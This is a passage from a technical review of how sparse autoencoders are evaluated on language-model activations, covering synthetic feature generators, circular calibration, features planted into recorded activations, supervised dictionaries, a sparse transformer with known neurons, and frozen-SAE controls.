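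Even results on the benchmark may not be comparable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* switches off the rule that scales a child's magnitude with its parent's, and its main experiment uses 16,384 latents. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with 100 active latents, TopK's average closest-match cosine was 0.83 and Matryoshka's was 0.38. No SAE with 4,096 latents could average 0.83 over all 16,384 features, because a latent that had to match four nearly perpendicular features would reach a cosine of only about 0.5 with each. Korznikov and colleagues must have used a much wider SAE or averaged over latents instead of features. A fair comparison would need the same generator version, SAE width and measure, and an L0 chosen by the same rule. Chanin found that MCC and F1 peak at different L0 values, so the choice of L0 can affect which SAE looks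 better.

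## Setting a generator from autoencoder statistics, and why that can be circular

A designer who wants realistic settings for a generator will probably measure the latents of a trained SAE and choose settings that match, which is called calibration. For some purposes, this is better than guessing. But the SAE is also the method under test, so if its latents misrepresent the model's features, the generator's ground truth will include those errors.

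### From latents to settings

To calibrate every part of a standard generator, an experimenter would run a trained SAE over a large sample of text and use four measurements:

- The share of tokens on which each latent fires becomes a firing probability $p_i$.
- The mean and spread of a latent's activation when it fires become the distribution of the magnitude $c_i$.
- The number of tokens on which two latents fire together, compared with the number expected by chance, becomes a correlation or a link in a tree.
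- Each column of the decoder matrix becomes a planted direction $d_i$.

No published generator seems to copy all four. Korznikov and colleagues took only the rough spread of frequencies from published SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify their Zipf law partly with SAE measurements, but also with word counts and a theory of how language models improve with size.

An experimenter could also copy the exact combinations of latents by using the SAE's reconstructions of real activations as the artificial data. Each reconstruction is a sum of known directions with known strengths, so it counts as planted data. Suppose that encoding a reconstruction returns exactly the latents that produced it, a property that Song and colleagues argue training encourages in TopK SAEs. The original SAE then recovers every planted feature without error, because the planted features are its own latents. It would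 do so even if those latents had nothing to do with the language model's features.

### The circular argument

When the copy is less complete, the same reasoning is harder to spot:

1. The planted features have the same statistics as the latents of an SAE trained on a language model.
2. New SAEs recover the planted features.
3. Therefore SAEs recover the language model's features.

The conclusion also depends on the latents having the same statistics as the model's features. The obvious reason to believe they do is that the SAE recovered the features, but the experiment is meant to test whether SAEs recover features.

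The circularity affects only good results. If SAEs fail on data that imitate their own latents, we can conclude that something is wrong with them without assuming that those latents resemble the language model's features. In Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform test, three of the four SAE types missed more than 90% of the planted features. This is a real failure on sparse, linear data, regardless of how closely the feature frequencies match those in a language model.

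### Two truths with the same latents

Different sets of features can produce the same latents. In the earlier example of absorption, a parent feature fires on 10% of samples and its child fires on 2%, always together with the parent. Both have magnitude 1, and their directions $d_P$ and $d_C$ are perpendicular. We will call this the hierarchical truth.

Now plant two features that never fire together. One has direction $d_P$ and fires on 8% of samples with magnitude 1. The other points halfway between $d_P$ and $d_C$ and fires on 2% of samples with magnitude $\sqrt{2}$. Call this the exclusive truth. Both generators produce exactly the same data:

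$$x = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on 90\% of samples} \\ d_P & \text{on 8\%} \\ d_P + d_C & \text{on 2\%} \end{cases}$$

An SAE with two latents and a sparsity penalty will tend toward absorption on this data. The table compares its latents with the two ground truths.

| | Hierarchical truth | Exclusive truth | Latents of an absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequencies | 10% and 2% | 8% and 2% | 8% and 2% |
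| Fire together | whenever the child fires | never | never |
| Cosine between directions | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Magnitudes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.41 | 1 and 1.41 |

If an experimenter copied these latents into a generator, the generator's features would be mutually exclusive, and an SAE trained on its data could score a perfect MCC of 1. If the real features are hierarchical, the same SAE has an MCC of only $(1 + 0.71)/2$, or about 0.85, and the parent's latent misses a fifth of the parent feature's firings.

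No statistic of the activations can distinguish these two ground truths, because the activations are identical. The experimenter would have to look at the text and notice, for instance, that every token for a poodle is also a token for a dog. If the magnitudes of parent and child varied independently, the activations would differ, because samples containing both would spread over a plane, while samples of the single merged feature would lie on a line. But as long as the SAE absorbed the parent, its latents would fire on 8% and 2% of samples under both ground truths, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart from latent frequencies alone.

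Something similar happens with real networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, except that one version kept the trained token embeddings. In many settings, SAEs trained on the copies had similar reconstruction quality and interpretability scores to SAEs trained on the original models. The interpretability gap was larger for the smallest models.

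The SAEs may still have described the random networks correctly because, as Heap and colleagues point out, a random network may preserve the simple, sparse structure of its input. But a generator matched only to these summary figures could resemble a trained network or a random one. Heap and colleagues could distinguish the two better by measuring how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while latents from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

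### Which way the errors go

Researchers know the direction of several errors that an experimenter would copy from an SAE's latents.

| What happens in the SAE | Resulting error in the generator |
|---|---|
| Rare features get no latent | too few rare features |
| Latents for rare features get too little training | those features fire too rarely |
| A child's latent absorbs its parent | the parent fires too rarely, the two seem mutually exclusive, and their directions are too similar |
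| One feature splits into several latents | too many features, each firing too rarely |
| An L1 penalty shrinks activations | magnitudes are too small |
| A threshold removes weak activations | too few weak firings |
| The experimenter chooses L0 | the number of active features reflects that choice |

Through feature splitting, a wide SAE may divide a feature for dogs into separate latents for dogs in stories, dogs in advertisements and dogs in veterinary advice. If the original feature fires on 6% of tokens and splits evenly, an experimenter who sets the generator from the SAE's statistics plants three features that each fire on 2% of tokens, never fire together and have nearly the same direction.

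These errors don't cancel in any predictable way, so an experimenter can't correct a calibrated generator by multiplying everything by one factor. Missing latents cut off the tail of the frequency distribution, while poor training makes the remaining tail too steep. Splitting raises the feature count and omission lowers it.

The copy can also contain many directions that aren't real features. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test, a generator built from the BatchTopK SAE's latents would have contained 3 real features and about 3,200 false ones. Another training run could also produce a different set of latents. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard SAEs trained from different random starts shared as little as 30% of their features.

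L0 is an especially suspect statistic to take from a TopK autoencoder, because the researcher sets it. The latents' frequencies add up to $k$ whatever the data contain. Peter and Søgaard used 64, 128 and 256 active latents in SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents respectively, so in all three the average latent fired on one token in 256. Their power laws describe how frequencies vary around an average that they chose. The choice of $k$ can also change the shape of the distribution, since a very high $k$ produces many dense latents, as in the GPT-2 SAEs of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

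Calibration then carries the first SAE's L0 into the next test. If that L0 was 64, the generator activates about 64 features per sample, so a new SAE with an L0 of 64 has the right setting for the synthetic data. If the language model really has 200 active features per token, an L0 of 64 is too low and makes the SAE mix features, but this test can't show that.

### How GPT-2 responds to artificial activations

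An experimenter can test a generator without SAE statistics by checking whether a language model responds to synthetic activations as it does to its own. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports such a test, using 1,000 activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small, each taken at the last token of a ten-token text. The experimenters moved each activation towards a target in 100 small steps and measured how far the final-layer activation moved as a result. The final-layer activation typically moved slowly at first and then jumped.

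When an activation in GPT-2 was moved in steps towards another real activation, the final layer changed fastest at step 41 on average. When the target was a random point drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the fastest change came later, at step 52.

Next, the experimenters built artificial targets from SAE latents. They took the active latents of a real activation, kept their number and strengths, and replaced the latents themselves in one of three ways:

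- For random targets, they picked the replacements at random.
- For sparsity-matched targets, they replaced each latent with one of the ten that fired about as often.
- For structured targets, they replaced the strongest latent with one of similar frequency whose cosine with the original was close to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations. They then chose the other latents so that each had the same cosine with the new strongest latent as its predecessor had with the old one.

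The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance measures how closely each set of results matched those for real targets. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Target | KS distance, steps of equal length | KS distance, steps of 1% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
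| Sparsity-matched latents | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| SAE reconstructions of real activations | 0.02 | 0.11 |

When the steps are equally long, the results improve as the experimenters match more properties. They conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", and that the relationships between latents matter.

The results in the other column weaken the case. Distance affects when the jump occurs, and structured targets are closer to the starting point than sparsity-matched ones. When each step covers 1% of the distance to the target, this advantage disappears, and structured targets do slightly worse than randomly chosen latents. The paper's text ranks randomly chosen latents below both other types in this comparison, which contradicts its own table. The best artificial target here was a structured one without the cosine rule for the strongest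 latent, with a KS distance of 0.17. So it is unclear how much of the score of 0.11 reflects realistic relationships between latents and how much reflects a realistic distance.

The experimenters also moved from artificial activations towards random points, looking for the flat regions where small changes to real activations have little effect on GPT-2. None of the artificial activations they tested reproduced these regions. Structured activations behaved much like random points, and GPT-2 was even more sensitive around sparsity-matched ones.

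However, SAE reconstructions of real activations did have flat regions. They use the same dictionary as the artificial activations, so its latents can produce realistic activations when combined correctly. The experimenters hadn't modelled which latents fire together. Latents active on the same token had an average cosine of 0.29, compared with zero for random directions. The artificial activations didn't closely match the distribution of these cosines. A generator calibrated one statistic at a time can therefore get the frequencies, strengths and some of the angles right but the combinations wrong.

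The study covers only one early layer of one small model. Its method also works only for generators that take their directions from the language model, since random planted directions wouldn't correspond to anything GPT-2 computes. Passing the test wouldn't show that the planted features are the model's true features, because any dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately enough should pass, including one whose latents mix several features.

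A generator can produce quite realistic activations without planted features. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activations from Llama models. It compared generated and real activations by the Fréchet distance, which depends on the means and covariances of the two sets. For the smaller Llama model, the best generator's activations were at a distance of 0.53 from real ones and SAE reconstructions were at 1.99, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart.

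A low Fréchet distance isn't enough to show that samples are realistic, because the random points in the GPT-2 experiment also had the right mean and covariance, and GPT-2 responded to them quite differently than to real activations. Luo, Feng and their colleagues also ran a more convincing test, in which they added noise to activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the diffusion model to denoise them. Putting the results back into the language model raised its loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. But nobody knows which features such a generator's samples contain, so it can't be used to measure recovery.

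### Settings from outside the SAE

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to take the settings from something other than an SAE. Song and colleagues counted tokens in a million-token sample of the Pile, a large text collection, and used the Zipf-like result to justify the frequencies in their generator. Prieto and colleagues took both frequencies and correlations from text in their bag-of-words setting. But word frequencies may differ from feature frequencies, because a model may have several features for one word or a single feature for thousands of words.

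Labelled concepts are a less circular source of statistics. If annotators have marked which tokens belong to French text or to legal terms, an experimenter can count how often each concept occurs and which ones occur together. The experimenter can then train a probe on these labels to get a direction and a typical strength for each concept. Labels also let the experimenter measure the SAE's bias. For example, spelling determines exactly which tokens start with S, so the experimenter can count how many of them the corresponding latent misses.

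People label concepts they have already thought of, and a probe needs many examples. Labels therefore give little information about rare features, for which SAE statistics are least reliable. A probe's direction may also include parts of other concepts that tend to occur with the labelled one, much as a latent's direction does.

### Comparing latents with latents

A calibrated generator treats an SAE's latents as if they were features. It is fairer to compare them with the latents of another SAE, trained on the generator's data:

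1. Train an SAE on real activations and record the statistics of its latents.
2. Choose settings for the generator.
3. Train the same kind of SAE on the artificial data, with the same width, L0 and number of samples.
4. Compare the two sets of latents, adjust the generator and repeat until they agree.

Shrinkage is a simple example. Suppose a model's feature always fires at 2, and the L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from every firing, so the latent outputs 1.5. If an experimenter copies this value and plants a magnitude of 1.5, the new SAE outputs 1.0 instead of 1.5, which shows that the planted magnitude was wrong. Planting a magnitude of 2 gives 1.5, which matches the original latent.

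This procedure can rule out settings but can't confirm them. The hierarchical and exclusive ground truths would both pass, since they lead to the same latents. More statistics, such as the spread over tokens that Heap and colleagues used, would rule out more settings, if the generator has something that corresponds to tokens.

Nobody seems to have published the full round trip, including the step in which the experimenter adjusts the generator, but several studies have done part of it. Conjecture's first comparison, in 2022, found large differences between planted and real data, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in early 2023. *Minor sparse coding update* compared SAEs on planted data with SAEs on a tiny language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions, and the recovery plots looked much more alike. However, this language model was much smaller than the one in the first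 comparison, so the better match may mean that tiny models resemble the generator, and it is weak evidence about larger ones.

In another partial comparison, Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on planted data made with Conjecture's recipe, on GloVe vectors (older word representations with 300 numbers each), and on Gaussian noise. The SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the planted data than to reconstruct the noise, and the difference from noise was smaller for the word vectors. By this measure the planted data are more clearly sparse than real word representations, although word vectors aren't a language model's internal activations.

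Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs was higher for frequent features in both planted and real data, but they didn't use this comparison to tune their generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, as future work, building generators on different hypotheses about how models represent features, then comparing SAE training on these generators with SAE training on language models. Compute shouldn't be an obstacle at the scale of their benchmark, where training one SAE for each of a hundred settings would take a little over a day on one GPU.

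### Reporting a range of settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write, "We do not know how to set hyperparameters", and their examples include the number of features and the levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition. They add that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model. A score from a single configuration is therefore hard to interpret, but an experimenter can still find out which conclusions hold across many configurations.

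Chanin partly did this when he repeated his audit of SAEBench on three altered versions of the benchmark. When he included deliberately damaged SAEs and an artificial perfect one, scores for sparse probing with 16 latents correlated with true MCC at between 0.58 and 1.00 on the original and all three altered versions. It seems safe to conclude that probing can separate very bad SAEs from very good ones.

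Among trained SAEs alone, the correlation was 0.49 on the standard version, 0.90 with more variable magnitudes, 1.00 with higher firing rates, and 0.00 with halved firing rates. Chanin attributes the zero to an unusual relationship between L0 and MCC in that version. These figures are rough, but someone who tested only one version could have concluded that probing ranks trained SAEs perfectly or not at all.

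The known errors in SAE statistics suggest where to widen the range of generator settings. An experimenter could start from calibrated settings, then add rare features, make parent features fire more often, and try numbers of active features well above and below the SAE's L0. If a design performs best in all these versions, its lead isn't due to one SAE's mistakes. But the versions also need to differ in what they contain. None of Chanin's four includes a signed dense direction, for example, so agreement among them can't show whether a result would hold with one present.

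## Hybrid tests: known features inside real activations

Varying a generator's settings tests only the properties that its designer thought to include. A hybrid testbed starts from real language model activations instead, so nobody has to model their frequencies, dense directions and noise. The experimenter makes only some of the features known, and the SAE has to find them among everything else in the activations.

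### Planting a direction in recorded activations

The most direct version adds an artificial feature to stored activations:

1. Run a language model on ordinary text and store its activations $x$ at one layer.
2. Choose a direction $d$ of length one, either at random or at a set cosine with a latent of an existing SAE.
3. Choose a firing rule, such as a biased coin toss for each token, so that $z$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.
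4. Add the feature at magnitude $c$:

$$x' = x + z\,c\,d$$

5. Train one SAE on the altered activations and another, from the same random start, on the originals.
6. In each SAE, find the latent closest to $d$ and compute its cosine with $d$ and its firing F1.

Repeating this with different frequencies, magnitudes and overlaps shows how weak or rare a feature can be before the SAE misses it.

The second SAE shows how well a latent matches $d$ when $d$ has not been planted. For a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random latents typically has a cosine of 0.09, so a match above 0.8 almost never happens by chance. The comparison matters more when the experimenter chooses a $d$ close to an existing latent.

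A latent can match a feature with a high cosine and still not fire when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Bal in which 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine above 0.90. Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 never did in a deliberately degraded one.

Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a single GPU to train one SAE with 73,728 latents, so training a new SAE for each planted feature would be slow, but the experimenter can plant many features at once. If 100 features each fire on one token in 1,000, with a squared magnitude equal to 1% of the activations' variance, together they raise the total variance by only about 0.1%.

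A coin toss makes the planted feature independent of the text. To test absorption, the rule has to depend on the text. For example, the planted feature could fire on a random half of the tokens that begin with S, which makes it a child of a feature the model is known to have. But the rule shouldn't copy an existing feature exactly. Suppose the planted feature fires on every French token, and the model already has a direction for French that is perpendicular to $d$ and twice as strong. The two directions then appear in the data only as their sum. An SAE that learns this sum has represented the data correctly, but its latent has a cosine of only 0.45 with $d$.

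### When a latent for the planted feature pays

The SAE has a fixed number of latents, so learning the planted feature means giving up something else. Leaving any feature out costs about $p\,c^2$ per token, so the exchange lowers the reconstruction error if

$$p\,c^2\,(1 - \rho^2) > \Delta_{\min}$$

where $\rho^2$ is the share of the planted signal that other latents already reproduce, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the average squared error that the least useful latent saves. In a TopK SAE, the planted feature also takes an active place from another latent whenever it fires, so the gain per firing shrinks by roughly that latent's squared output.

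The fully trained BatchTopK SAE that Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B explains 85% of the variance with 73,728 latents, an average of about 0.0012% per latent. If the latents' contributions fall in proportion to $1/\text{rank}$, close to the power laws that Peter and Søgaard fitted, the least useful latent explains about a twelfth of that average. The table gives the lowest firing rate at which learning a planted feature would reduce the error enough to make up for losing an average latent, and the same for the least useful one. These estimates ignore overlap and the active place that the planted feature would take up.

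| Squared magnitude, share of total variance | Magnitude relative to the background's spread along $d$ | Rate needed to replace an average latent | Rate needed to replace the weakest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 1 in 90 tokens | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4% | 9.6 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 41,000 |

These rates are optimistic for weak features. In the first row, the planted signal is only 1.5 times the usual variation along a random direction, so an encoder that reads along $d$ would often respond to background as if it were signal, even where the loss favours a latent. If one direction holds most of the variance, as in many of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the experimenter should exclude it when setting the magnitude. Otherwise "1% of the variance" could be larger than everything else in the activation.

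Planting would let an experimenter check such predictions on real activations, but researchers rarely use it for SAEs. Shi and colleagues review synthetic generators, board-game models and tasks built from sentence templates as sources of known features. No one seems to have published a recovery curve for a direction planted in recorded activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) takes its directions from a Gemma Scope SAE but builds the whole activation artificially.

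*How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026) uses the same design in brain research, adding known effects to real scalp recordings before looking for traces of speech in them. For two families of measures, the smallest detectable effect was between 0.05 and 0.10 on the paper's scale, with one exception at 0.40. The paper also tests an effect that a good measure should not respond to, a single source reaching several sensors at the same moment. One common measure of synchrony gave 0.75, while a more robust one gave 0.05. An SAE test could include a similar check by planting something that should not get its own latent, such as a little extra random noise.

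### A planted feature has no role in the model

The language model neither computes nor uses the planted direction, because the experimenter adds it after the model has run. Adding it during the run would not help much, since it would disturb the model's computation. Planting can therefore show that an SAE finds a direction in the data, but not that it finds the directions a model uses.

Even if an SAE recovers 90% of the planted features, it may not have recovered 90% of the model's own features. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a later catch, which works only if tagged fish are as easy to catch as the others. But a planted feature with a random direction, a constant magnitude and independent firing may be much easier to find than a real one with close neighbours and a parent.

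Failure is more informative, because real activations make the background realistically difficult. An SAE that misses a strong planted feature firing on one token in 500 probably misses some real features of that kind too. However, a planted feature may face worse interference than a real one. Prieto and colleagues' networks arranged directions so that much of the interference was helpful or easy to suppress, and a planted direction is not part of any such arrangement.

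### Known features from a task

Supervised dictionaries start from features that the model uses. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Three attributes describe each prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

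The supervised feature for each value of an attribute is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the three relevant features to the overall average approximates the activation well. Plain averages work because the attributes vary independently in this set of prompts. Where they don't, Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression.

To check that GPT-2 relies on these features, the experimenters swapped one for another inside the model, for instance replacing the feature for "Mary" with the feature for another name. They compared this with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the other name. The two edits led to the same prediction at least 80% of the time.

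SAEs gave less control than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on the task's own prompts could change the order attribute and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but they needed more edits. Those trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more edits. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than the normal task SAEs and about as well as the web-text SAEs. This is discouraging for the web-text SAEs, although they had to cover all kinds of text, while the frozen ones had to reconstruct only one kind of sentence.

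Of the published experiments, one by Makelov and colleagues is the closest to planting. One attention head in GPT-2 receives both names, and removing either changes the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. Yet the SAEs learned latents for many names in the "Mary" role and few in the "John" role. The supervised features for the "Mary" role had slightly larger norms, so the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of them from the real activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more "John" names the SAEs learned latents for. The researchers call the effect feature occlusion.

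The condition for gaining a latent predicts this. If a name is equally common in both roles, $p$ is the same for both, so the role with the larger magnitude gains the latent. But subtracting the "Mary" features also removes their interference with the "John" features, which would make the "John" features easier to detect even if the two roles didn't compete for latents. The experiment removes competition and interference together, so it can't separate their effects.

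The supervised dictionary is only a partial ground truth because it covers names and word order but leaves out whatever else the activations contain. People also chose the attributes. The SAEs often split the two-valued order attribute into many latents, which is a flaw if the model has one feature for order, but not if it has several.

Board games have a longer list of known properties because the rules determine the state of the board. Shi and colleagues summarize work by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to continue chess games. Linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly, with scores of 0.98. The best SAEs scored 0.85 when several latents could contribute to each property, and 0.48 when each property had to match a single latent. The scores can be misleading, however. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 because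 pieces that haven't moved are easy to guess. Without the starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. A text-based planting rule can mislead in the same way, since a latent may appear to detect the planted feature when it only detects the words that trigger it. The SAE trained on unaltered activations would reveal this.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the idea to sentences, with concepts such as "the verb is *see*" fixed in advance. Unsurprisingly, TopK SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with the labels. The lower score could mean that the TopK SAEs failed or that they divided the sentences in another reasonable way.

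### A language model with known neurons

Instead of adding known features to an existing model, an experimenter can train a model that has them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its activations have 256 dimensions. The unusual part is the MLP, the sublayer that processes each token separately. In every layer it has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active may fire:

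$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

Each neuron has a fixed output vector, a column of $V_{\text{out}}$, so the sublayer's output is a sum of eight known vectors with known strengths. A standard generator produces sums of the same form, but here the directions, frequencies and combinations come from training on language.

The experimenters trained a TopK SAE on the output of a middle layer, using favorable settings of 8,192 latents with eight active at a time. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same sparse form but predicts the sublayer's output from its input. The SAE's reconstruction error was under 4%, and the transcoder's prediction error was about 1%. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest learned direction, for these settings and several others.

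| Sparsity rule | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24, so the SAE learned something, but far less than its reconstruction would lead one to expect. This is surprising because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the planted data with 3,200 equally frequent features in 100 dimensions. Both settings have 32 features per dimension, and interference is weaker in the Sparse Transformer ($\sqrt{K/D}$ is 0.18 against 0.45), so by the usual measures it should be the easier test. Uneven frequencies, neurons that fire together and similar output vectors are all plausible reasons why it isn't, and the plainest form of the standard generator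 leaves out all three. The average also gives rare neurons the same weight as common ones, although learning them lowers the SAE's loss much less.

Among the SAEs, TopK did best and Matryoshka worst, as in Korznikov and colleagues' rerun of SynthSAEBench, though TopK's lead was much smaller. Part of the lead may come from the model, which keeps a fixed number of neurons active, as a TopK SAE does.

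Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina conclude that imitating a computation identifies features more reliably than reconstructing its output. They note that the transcoder kept its advantage when its sparsity rule differed from the model's. But all these transcoders still project the input onto learned directions and keep the largest values, which is also how the model determines which neurons fire. The SAE receives only the mixed output and must infer which eight neurons produced it. The transcoder would lose some of this advantage in an ordinary model, whose neurons are not so sparse.

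### Does enforced sparsity make the model unusual?

The formula that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina fitted to 35 models implies that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by only about 3%, and that making the MLP 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. A sparse model can therefore predict text well, but ordinary models don't necessarily work the same way.

The sparse neurons seem easier to describe than neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. In one test, a second language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict when it fired. These predictions scored 0.87 for the sparse neurons and 0.61 for the ordinary ones, where chance is 0.50. One sparse neuron responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

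The training procedure also resembles that of an SAE. It keeps the largest activations and restarts any neuron that fires less than five times per million tokens. The restart rule removes very rare features, so the feature frequencies don't come from language alone. The known features may also suit SAEs better than a model's own features would, as with a generator set from SAE latents. The SAE's poor score is more telling because it came despite this possible advantage.

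A neuron is also not necessarily a feature. If two neurons always fired together with equal strength and had perpendicular output vectors, an SAE could sensibly represent them with one latent, but that latent would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each vector. The known vectors also cover only the MLP's output. Most SAEs read the residual stream, which also contains the token's embedding and the output of the attention layers, and the Sparse Transformer has no list of features for those parts.

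In a second experiment, closer to ordinary models, the experimenters trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of about 8%. Each dense neuron mixed around 150 of the sparse ones, and sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share the same dense neurons. An SAE could be trained on the dense neurons' activity and scored against the original 8,192 sparse neurons. This would test how well it recovers features that came from text after a network has learned its own way to compress them.

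### Frozen SAEs as a control

A different kind of test needs no known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, uses partly frozen SAEs trained on real activations as a control for the proxy scores. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several of the scores, including interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

The frozen SAEs came in three versions. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a fixed, random encoder. The next table gives the details for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

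| SAE | Explained variance | Classification, one latent | Classification, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single damaged version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The paper's headline figures are from the best version for each measure, so the 0.69 for classification comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing comes from the decoder kept near its initial values. Across both models and all the layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent classification and 20 of 30 on editing, though the gaps were often small.

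The frozen decoder's editing score also fits the earlier result from GPT-2, since editing was clearly worse with a truly frozen decoder than with a trained one in both studies. Shi and colleagues contrast the two studies because frozen directions did badly in one and seemed to match trained ones in the other, but the directions that matched could still change during training.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random start, so these latents can't line up with it exactly. They can still carry a good part of it, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. That is more than the SAE averaged in the Sparse Transformer. Tightening the limit on the decoder's movement to 0.95 left room for a cosine of only about 0.31, but editing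 fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and one-latent classification from 0.66 to 0.64. The scores therefore don't depend much on that extra freedom, and the criticism of the measures mostly stands.

Planting a feature would add a measure on which these controls can't do well by accident. With 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the closest latent in a frozen decoder would typically have a cosine of 0.09 with a random planted direction, and a decoder kept near its start could reach at most about 0.67. Only an SAE that had learned the direction could pass 0.8. However, the encoder still trains in both controls, so either might detect when the planted feature fires even though its decoder lacks the feature's direction. The experimenter would therefore need to report firing F1 separately.
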